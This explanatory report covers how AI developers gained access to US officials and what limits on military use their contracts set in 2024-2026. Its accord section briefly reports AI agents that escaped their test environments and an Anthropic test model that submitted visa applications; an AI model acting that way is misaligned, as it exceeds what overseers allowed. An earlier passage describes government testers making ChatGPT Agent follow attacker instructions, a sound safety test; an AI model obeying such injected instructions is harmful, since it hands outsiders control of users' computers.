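In all these examples, officials may have wanted to meet the companies even without the contracts. OpenAI is famous, makes a product that the government wants and spends money on lobbying, so its contracts are only one possible reason for its meetings. An experiment can separate such reasons. Nobody has run one on defense contractors, but *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports one on political donors.

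The researchers worked with a political organization that was asking members of Congress to support a bill. The organization wrote to 191 congressional offices to request meetings with some of its members who lived in the district. Everyone who would attend had given money to political campaigns, but the researchers chose at random whether each request described them as local campaign donors or as local constituents. Because the descriptions were assigned at random, a difference in the responses could not come from the donors being better informed or better connected.

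When the request mentioned only constituents, 2.4 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 percent when it mentioned donors. When meetings with other senior staff are included, donors got access three to four times as often. The first comparison is based on about a dozen meetings, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a busy office decides who meets its senior people partly by what a visitor may have to offer.

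That much probably applies to contractors too, since a Pentagon official also has too little time and may prefer a visitor who can solve a problem. The rest of the comparison is weaker. Donors give money to politicians, who need it to win elections, whereas the Pentagon pays its contractors and its officials don't run for office. A contractor wants something from the official it meets, so the official could even expect the company to come when called. The experiment also measured only who got a meeting, not whether the meeting changed anyone's vote.

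The experiment also suggests that political donations could explain meetings between AI executives and the White House. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund in 2025. If Musk or Brockman meets the president, his company's defense contract may have little to do with the meeting.

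### Testing models and screening nuclear questions

Developers had contact with government safety specialists before they had direct Pentagon contracts. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, test their major new models before and after release. The institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, bought nothing from the companies. Anthropic was already selling through Amazon's marketplace for intelligence agencies, but OpenAI did not receive its first direct Pentagon award until ten months later.

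This contact was about safety from the start. In one case, the center's staff attacked ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for a user. They combined two previously unknown security flaws with a trick that made the agent follow an attacker's instructions. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The testers were technical staff who did not set policy for the armed forces, but their findings give officials an account of what the models can do that is independent of the company's own briefings.

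Anthropic's work with the NNSA began in April 2024, before the company had announced any sale to an intelligence agency. The NNSA wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Testing this properly required classified knowledge that the agency's specialists were not allowed to disclose. Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with the government.

To get around both problems, the specialists tested Claude in a secure environment and then wrote a list of signs that separate a worrying nuclear question from an innocent one, leaving out anything secret. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, and tried it on several hundred invented examples. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the worrying ones and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, such as questions about medical isotopes or power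 stations. When Anthropic reported this in August 2025, the classifier was already running on part of Claude's real traffic. There, when events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the headlines, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing the news.

Here the government influenced the developer, since the NNSA's list determined what Anthropic's classifier would catch. It is harder to see how Anthropic influenced the government, because the classifier restricts members of the public and does not affect how the United States uses AI in its own nuclear forces.

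Lawrence Livermore, which the NNSA oversees, gave its staff access to Claude fifteen months after the safety work began. If there was a causal link, the contact probably led to the contract. Officials who had spent a year testing Claude had good reason to feel comfortable buying it. A finding that suppliers have more meetings with officials would therefore not show that the contracts led to the meetings.

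### Anthropic and the White House after the Pentagon ban

The best test so far came from Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon business. In April 2026, a month after the exclusion, Anthropic was meeting senior officials at the White House. If access to policymakers depended on having a contract, losing the Pentagon's business should have cut off that access, at least for a while.

The reason was Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had warned government officials about it before announcing it on April 7, and gave access only to selected organizations so they could repair their systems. Within hours of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered bank executives to warn them about the model. A week later, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury wanted access to it.

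In mid-April, Amodei discussed Mythos with senior administration officials at the White House, and both sides called the meeting productive, according to DW. On April 19, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos, even though the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of, had excluded Anthropic as a security risk the month before. No public document shows that the agency had a waiver. On May 1, Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk but that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

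On the same day, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its networks. The Washington Times (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February. Nvidia makes the chips that most AI models run on, and Reflection is a young developer of open models. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) reported that the systems would go onto Impact Level 6 and 7 networks to help with decisions in complex operations. Anthropic therefore had the White House's attention over its new model even though it had no part in the Pentagon's main program for classified AI.

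By April, Anthropic had spent almost two years selling to intelligence agencies and knew people there. The NSA was also one of its users, on terms that neither has published. The case therefore doesn't show how officials would treat a company that had never supplied the government. But the earlier contacts can't explain the timing, because officials became interested when Mythos appeared, after Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon had collapsed.

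A very capable model will get its developer plenty of official attention, and not all of it is welcome. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, to the public three days earlier. It withdrew both models from every customer, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

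### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By autumn, policy discussions about AI risk had moved to the White House, where Trump signed a one-page accord with company leaders on September 29, 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the industry signers as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an outside auditor to check that the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The accord is voluntary, and the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it covers. It states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

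Trump said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Michael, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) head Andrew Ferguson and government personnel chief Scott Kupor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. According to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and is supposed to hear from consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

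These people do make policy, but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force itself has no budget or legal powers. Any binding rule would have to come from its leaders' own agencies, the president or Congress. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027. It also ordered a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other civilian technology with military uses, and the control of AI models.

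Some companies may have an advantage through that council. The first members Trump named, in March 2026, included Huang, Zuckerberg and Google co-founder Sergey Brin, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nvidia, Google and OpenAI signed network deals with the Pentagon that spring, but Meta did not. Membership seems to follow wealth and standing in the technology industry more closely than defense sales.

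The force also supervises companies. Michael is to build a system for AI developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Anthropic now has a new reason to deal with Michael, who called it a supply-chain risk. Although OpenAI has a Pentagon contract, Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation into both it and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments.

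On December 3, the leaders of the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies at the meeting were the accord's six signers. Few meetings between officials and AI developers in 2026 dealt so directly with safety, and companies qualified for this one by signing the accord.

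The table compares the companies in the Pentagon's May deals with those that took part in the accord.

| Company | Pentagon network deal, May 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | Meeting on deadlines, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Signed | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Signed | Yes |
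| Meta | No | Signed | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Attended, declined to sign | Not named |
| Amazon | Yes | Attended, declined to sign | Not named |
| Reflection | Yes | Not a signer | Not named |

### Contract or capability

Four of the seven companies with Pentagon deals signed the accord, as did two companies without one. Microsoft and Amazon could have joined but declined. Companies did not need a Pentagon network deal to discuss AI safety with the president or the task force, and Reflection had a deal but was not among the signers.

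Contracts may still bring some benefit that the table doesn't show. It leaves out the many AI companies that had neither a deal nor an invitation, and if they were included, suppliers would look much better connected than the rest. But policymakers would listen to Nvidia, Google and Microsoft even if these companies had never sold the Pentagon anything, because they employ many people and their spending on data centers has helped to drive the economy and the stock market. Their size helps to explain both the contracts and the invitations.

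Having the best model doesn't fully explain access to policymakers either. Huang sat next to Trump at the White House lunch, though Nvidia is known for its chips, and Meta was there without the leading model. Capability matters most when a model does something officials urgently want or fear. Officials both wanted and feared what Mythos could do, which is probably why Anthropic got meetings in April that it had not secured in March through its advisers or its two years as a supplier.

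For a large frontier developer, then, the first premise of the access argument is mostly wrong if it means that the company needs a contract to reach people who make AI policy. The premise is more plausible for a small company that officials would otherwise ignore, and for the Pentagon's internal decisions, such as how far analysts may trust a model on a classified network. Outsiders may not know that such a decision is coming, while a supplier's cleared staff may work near the people who will make it. The June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security could increase this kind of access, since it calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

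## Limits on use written into contracts

A developer that can't change the Pentagon's policy can still try to set the rules for its own model. Suppose the company whose model mistakes buses for troop carriers gets a ban on night use into its contract. Commanders then have to leave the model off at night, even if the company never persuaded them that night use was dangerous. Tillipman points out that contracts bind only the parties who sign them, so the ban doesn't apply to a rival's model. The ban counts as influence only if commanders would otherwise have used the model at night, so a clause that repeats an existing legal ban may change nothing.

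The Pentagon wanted no limits on its use of AI beyond those set by law. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this order covers technical filters as well as contract terms. The test for the deals that followed is therefore whether a developer's limits would stop any lawful use.

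### Five ways to limit a model

A developer can usually monitor requests to an ordinary commercial service for misuse. On a classified network, the requests are secret, and the developer's employees need security clearances and the government's permission to read them. This makes some limits much harder to check than others.

| Limit | How it works | Who can check it on a classified network | Who can change it |
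|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Lists banned uses for customers in general | Government staff; the developer only if someone tells it | The developer, unless the contract overrides the policy |
| Contract clause | Makes a limit part of the government's agreement | Government staff, and perhaps a court much later | Both sides together, or the government alone if the clause depends on its own policy |
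| Cloud-only deployment | Keeps the model in data centers and off drones, vehicles and laptops | The developer and the cloud provider, as long as they control the copies | The developer, by supplying a copy for other hardware |
| Safety stack | Filters, monitors or refuses requests | Cleared developer staff, if they may read the logs | The developer or the government, depending on the contract |
| Developer staff in the loop | Puts cleared employees where they may notice misuse | Those employees, for the work that officials show them | The Pentagon, through its control of access to sites and systems |

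A usage policy is the weakest of these limits. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that when an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software, the seller's policy is the default starting point. The Pentagon's prototype agreements have no such default, so the policy binds the military only if the two sides write it in. Even then, the developer may never learn of a breach. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the US military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he did not know.

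A developer can enforce a contractual limit on use, but usually too late to prevent a violation. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disagrees with the government typically has to keep working and claim money afterwards. A prototype agreement may lack even that remedy. OpenAI says it could end its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, but by then the banned use would already have happened.

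Cloud-only deployment is easier to check. If the developer never supplies a copy of the model that can run on a drone, the military can't install one there. OpenAI has promised not to put its models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field that does its own computing. But this limit is narrow, because a device in the field can still exchange data with a model in a data center.

A developer's safety stack is the set of filters, monitors and trained refusals in or around its model. It can block a request as it arrives, which no contract clause can do, but only if it recognizes the request as misuse. If an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones spend most nights at the same address, a filter might infer from the coordinates that the phones were in the United States. It could not determine whether their owners were Americans or whether a court had approved the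 search.

It is also unclear who controls the filters. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, and the published text doesn't settle which provision prevails if a filter blocks a lawful request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped the company's models would be good enough that the government would work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he wasn't relying on a contractual right. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, also bars suppliers from materially modifying a system in use without the government's approval.

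There is evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals from AI models. A contract document quoted in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026. In the copy that the government released, all the text under the relevant heading is blacked out, so outsiders can't check the final wording.

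Employees can notice things that a filter misses, if they see the work. The February 27 document allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations, but their job is to help the military use the models. An expert in national security law consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* was very skeptical that OpenAI's staff would have a meaningful role in sensitive operations. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". The government blacked out all of the document's "System Oversight" section. The papers released so far on Google and xAI have no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network agreements in September.

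### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google put in writing

The public knows about Anthropic's limits mainly from the company's own description. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Anthropic wanted both uses to be exceptions to "any lawful use", so they would have been barred even where they were legal.

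These exceptions were narrow. Anthropic accepted lawful foreign intelligence work and described partly autonomous weapons as vital to defending democracies. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. Anthropic's limit allowed this use as long as people chose which targets to attack. Amodei also did not define "mass", so it is unclear how many Americans an agency could have investigated before reaching the limit.

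OpenAI published excerpts from its contract on February 28, along with three "red lines". Two matched Anthropic's limits, and the third banned high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens. The red lines are company policy and go further than the published contract language. One is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." Under the contract, the model may not "independently direct" such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Similarly, the contract's limit on high-stakes automated decisions covers only those that the same rules reserve for a human.

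The February text requires intelligence work involving private information to comply with several named laws and orders and with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. It also prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". These limits apply within a general permission to use the model for all lawful purposes.

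After heavy criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their agreement, which OpenAI published on March 2. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon states that it understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through commercially acquired personal information. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement, but neither published sentence includes that exclusion.

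Google's terms are known only from press reports. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed a report, based on one unnamed source, that the Pentagon could use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web reported that Google then confirmed the deal. According to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, a single sentence in the agreement covers both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons: the models are "not intended for", and "should not be used for", either use "without appropriate human oversight and control".

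This wording mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published text does not. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", the usual wording for a binding duty. The phrase about human oversight may also apply to surveillance, in which case Google's contract would allow mass surveillance with enough human supervision. The contract also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Tom's Hardware reports that Google must also help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks, so the company may have to remove technical limits that could have made up for a weak clause.

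Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Before the deal became public, more than 580 Google employees had urged the company in a letter to reject all classified work, arguing that it could not otherwise be sure of avoiding these harms (quoted in The Decoder).

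### An agency buys location data

Suppose a Pentagon office buys the location histories of two million phones from a data broker, a company that sells personal records gathered from apps and other sources. Some of the phones belong to Americans. The office asks OpenAI's model to work out where each owner sleeps, works and prays.

Agencies already buy this kind of data without warrants. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, but the executive branch has never publicly explained how its purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment. No independent court has ruled on these purchases either, according to Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*.

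Under the February text, the office could probably go ahead. The limit covered "private information", and officials could argue that records anyone can buy aren't private. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, reported that the original language did not prevent the use of data from brokers. Even if the records counted as private, the contract prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring. An intelligence office would need a defined foreign intelligence purpose, such as finding people who carry money for a hostile army, and officials could argue that this purpose was itself a constraint.

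The March additions limit lawful use because they specifically mention commercially acquired data. If the office picked 40 Americans by name and asked the model to follow their phones, it would be deliberately tracking them, which the new wording prohibits even if the law doesn't.

The additions offer less protection when the office says it is looking for foreigners. It could use the model to check all two million phones for visits to a foreign military base. The model would process the Americans' movements too, but the office would call this incidental. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data generated by a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1 percent of the users were American, the purchase would have covered 980,000 Americans, arguably without any "deliberate" tracking of them. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" may "swallow the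 prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance broadly or controls what happens to incidental results.

The answer is less clear in a third version, where the office buys the data to look for foreigners and later searches the same file for particular Americans. The government has long maintained that collecting data is surveillance but searching it afterwards is not. OpenAI could respond that the March text refers to the "use" of bought information and lists tracking and monitoring separately from surveillance. That would be a good argument, but the published excerpts define none of these words, and the Pentagon would be the first to interpret them.

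The promised exclusion of the NSA and similar agencies would keep the model from some of its most likely users. Laperruque asks whether it would also cover joint task forces that include intelligence staff, or an ordinary Pentagon office that ran searches on an intelligence agency's behalf. OpenAI has not answered either question in the text it has published.

### A model in a data center picks targets for a drone

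In the second case, a drone sends video to a data center, where OpenAI's model identifies a vehicle as an enemy launcher and sends back an order to fire. No person approves the shot. OpenAI argued that its agreement could not lead to fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would require a model on board. *All Lawful Use* replies that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can. The cloud-only rule would not prevent the attack while the radio link worked, though it would still be a nuisance to the Pentagon because an enemy could jam the link and cut the drone off from the model.

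The contract clause applies only if a law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The most relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the US government has called it a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation.

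A commander might decide that choosing the area, the type of target and the hours of the mission was enough human judgment. If the Pentagon agreed, no rule would require a person to approve each shot, and OpenAI's clause would not ban the drone's attack. If the Pentagon's policy did require approval, the clause would ban the attack, but the policy would already ban it. The March additions don't change this, because they cover only surveillance.

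The result changes if a person approves each target before the drone fires. The model then isn't directing the weapon "independently", and the use would fall outside Anthropic's definition of a fully autonomous weapon. Human approval might be a weak safeguard in practice. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing each AI-generated target. One operator described adding no value except as "a stamp of approval". None of the three companies has published a minimum review time or a rule on what the reviewer must check.

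OpenAI could still program its safety stack to refuse drone video or requests to select targets. Such a filter would limit use much more firmly than the contract. Tillipman notes the irony that OpenAI's control over its technology might constrain the Pentagon more than the clauses the Pentagon rejected from Anthropic. Whether it does depends on undisclosed terms about who can override the filters.

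The table gives the likely effect of the companies' wording alone, without any filters.

| Use | Anthropic's limits, as described | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI, March 2 | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking 40 named Americans with bought data | Unclear; may not be "mass" surveillance | Probably allowed | Banned | Unclear; may not be "mass" surveillance |
| Profiling everyone in a large file of Americans' bought data | Banned | Probably allowed | Banned if deliberate | "Should not", with no right to veto |
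| Searching for foreigners in a file that includes many Americans | Unclear | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Cloud model selects and attacks targets without human approval | Banned | Allowed unless a rule requires human control | Same as in February | "Should not" without appropriate oversight; no right to veto |
| Model proposes targets and a person approves each one | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed if oversight is "appropriate" |

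### Whether the contract freezes the rules

Because much of OpenAI's wording depends on laws and policies, the Pentagon could loosen some of the limits by rewriting its own rules. OpenAI said it had prevented this by having the contract refer to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its models would have to meet those standards even if the rules changed. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

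Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded that the published contract wording does not freeze the law. Courts normally read phrases such as "lawful purposes" as referring to the law in force when the parties carry out the contract. In 1871, a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free lifetime passes to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court held in 1911 that the Mottleys could no longer enforce the deal. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had taken over failing competitors after regulators promised them favorable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules, and the Court held that the promise could not block the new law, though the government might owe damages.

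These cases are less decisive than Howard and Versweyveld suggest. Both involved laws that took away something a contract had promised. OpenAI worries instead that the Pentagon will relax a rule and then use the model in ways the old rule prohibited. Following the stricter old rule would not normally break the new one. The Pentagon could presumably promise to keep following the old rule, and might owe OpenAI a remedy if it broke that promise.

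A promise to freeze the law at signing needs clear wording, however, and Howard and Versweyveld's argument is stronger on this point. Some international investment contracts contain a "freezing clause", under which only the laws in force at signing apply. OpenAI's published excerpts contain no such clause, and the experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in a US government contract. The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023. Tillipman thinks this gives the claim limited support, since the date suggests a particular version. But the sentence with the date concerns testing, and Howard and Versweyveld think it only describes the directive and doesn't promise to keep following it. The dates attached to the surveillance laws are even weaker evidence, because "FISA Act of 1978" is a name for a law that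 Congress has amended many times.

Other lawyers thought OpenAI had overstated its protections. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, said the February text's only real restriction, beyond obeying the law, was that the Pentagon had to follow its own policy, which it could change whenever it wanted. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, increasingly doubted that the terms were substantive restrictions. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who had called everything after "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing".

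Tillipman explains that even a contract clause that repeats the law can give a company a new remedy. OpenAI generally could not sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the Pentagon had broken its contract with the company. The March additions to the contract also appear to prohibit some tracking that the law allows.

Whether the contract keeps older rules in force became a practical question in June, when NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09. But OpenAI might gain little even if it is right that the contract does so. The 2023 version of the directive already lets the Pentagon decide how much human judgment is "appropriate," and the surveillance laws of early 2026 let the government buy Americans' location data.

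### Who should set the limits

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to leaving the military's rules and policies to one private company. Voters can't replace Dario Amodei as they can a president or a member of Congress. A company that can refuse to help with mass surveillance could also refuse something that most voters wanted, such as monitoring the army of a country where it hoped to build data centers. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility, including which guardrails should restrain the military.

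The objection is most convincing when a company could judge missions one by one or shut down a model during an operation. Amodei disclaimed the first power. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to agree in advance to fixed limits that commanders could plan around.

Defenders of such limits can also reply that a seller may choose its terms. Tillipman points out that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time. The government often buys commercial software on commercial terms, and agencies that order through GSA's master agreements generally inherit the limits GSA accepted. The Pentagon can reject a seller's terms and buy elsewhere, which Amodei called the Pentagon's prerogative. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia,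 Microsoft and Amazon had accepted "any lawful purpose" or similar terms for classified work, and only Anthropic had refused.

The Pentagon's access to other suppliers weakens Michael's objection, but it also gives the limit less effect. A limit has the most effect when the Pentagon can't get a comparable model elsewhere, which is also when it looks most like a private company making military policy.

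The objection applies more strongly to Anthropic's limit on surveillance than to its limit on autonomous weapons. The company said that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and it offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, which the Pentagon had not accepted. Similarly, a crane maker won't approve loads its crane can't lift. The maker knows the crane better than the customer does, and may change the limit when it builds a stronger one. The surveillance limit is more political. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values however well the model worked, and an AI company has no special authority on that subject.

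Amodei argued for the surveillance limit on the grounds that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government could already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Analysts could never have read all of them, but an AI model can combine them into a detailed picture of any person's life. On this view, Congress never really chose to allow this kind of mass surveillance, because the cost of human labor had made it impractical. Members of both parties have opposed the purchases, but officials could reply that Congress knows about the practice and has not banned it.

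Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) argues that mass surveillance is already unlawful and that autonomous weapons under current conditions would probably violate international law, which makes it puzzling that Anthropic needed exceptions at all. Part of the reason is that an explicit ban leaves less room for interpretation. Without one, the Pentagon would decide what was lawful when it used the model, and a court might not review that decision for years, if ever.

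Congress could settle much of this by writing limits into law, which would also answer the democratic objection better than any contract could. A statute would apply to every supplier's model, and the Pentagon could not escape it by changing a directive or signing with a competitor. In Nguyen and Horowitz, Nguyen argues that the authority to set these limits belongs with Congress, and recommends putting the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into defense and intelligence legislation.

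In late April, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI. By mid-June, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The following month, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Committee approval does not make those rules binding on the Pentagon.

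Congress would also have to define its terms. Tan (2026) warned in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. A law that required "appropriate" human judgment without defining the term would leave the drone case about as unresolved as OpenAI's contract did.

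## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The Pentagon used Claude for almost two years under rules that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Then it told Anthropic to drop both limits, and the company refused. Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The government accepted most of the facts in the order but disagreed about what they meant. A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a closely related case.

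### Three months of emails

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's shared AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December 4 to March 4, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft contract language. On January 9, during this exchange, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" terms, which left Michael little room to concede.

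On January 15 Amodei sent Michael a detailed proposal. He wrote that the guardrails came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier. But Anthropic also objected on grounds of conscience, saying that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The government's lawyers later made use of that objection.

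Michael came to believe that Anthropic wanted a say in combat. According to his declaration to the court, the company's leaders told him on December 4 that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Allowing exceptions would have made the red lines looser, but an officer would have had to phone a company for permission during an operation, so Michael had some reason to call this an "approval role". Lin found no other evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role.

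Another dispute concerned a military operation in which the Pentagon had used Claude. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about it. The government's records don't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or doubted that the job was right. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

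By then both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the noise.

### The ultimatum and the bans

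Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors and none would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what the country needs for its defense.

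These threats are hard to reconcile, because a supply-chain risk is something the military should get rid of, while the Defense Production Act is for things it can't do without. Hegseth may simply have been listing every measure available to him.

Amodei refused on February 26, saying in a public statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some other agencies got six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that time.

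A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban covered even uses unrelated to military work, such as an Army boot supplier using Claude to write its advertisements.

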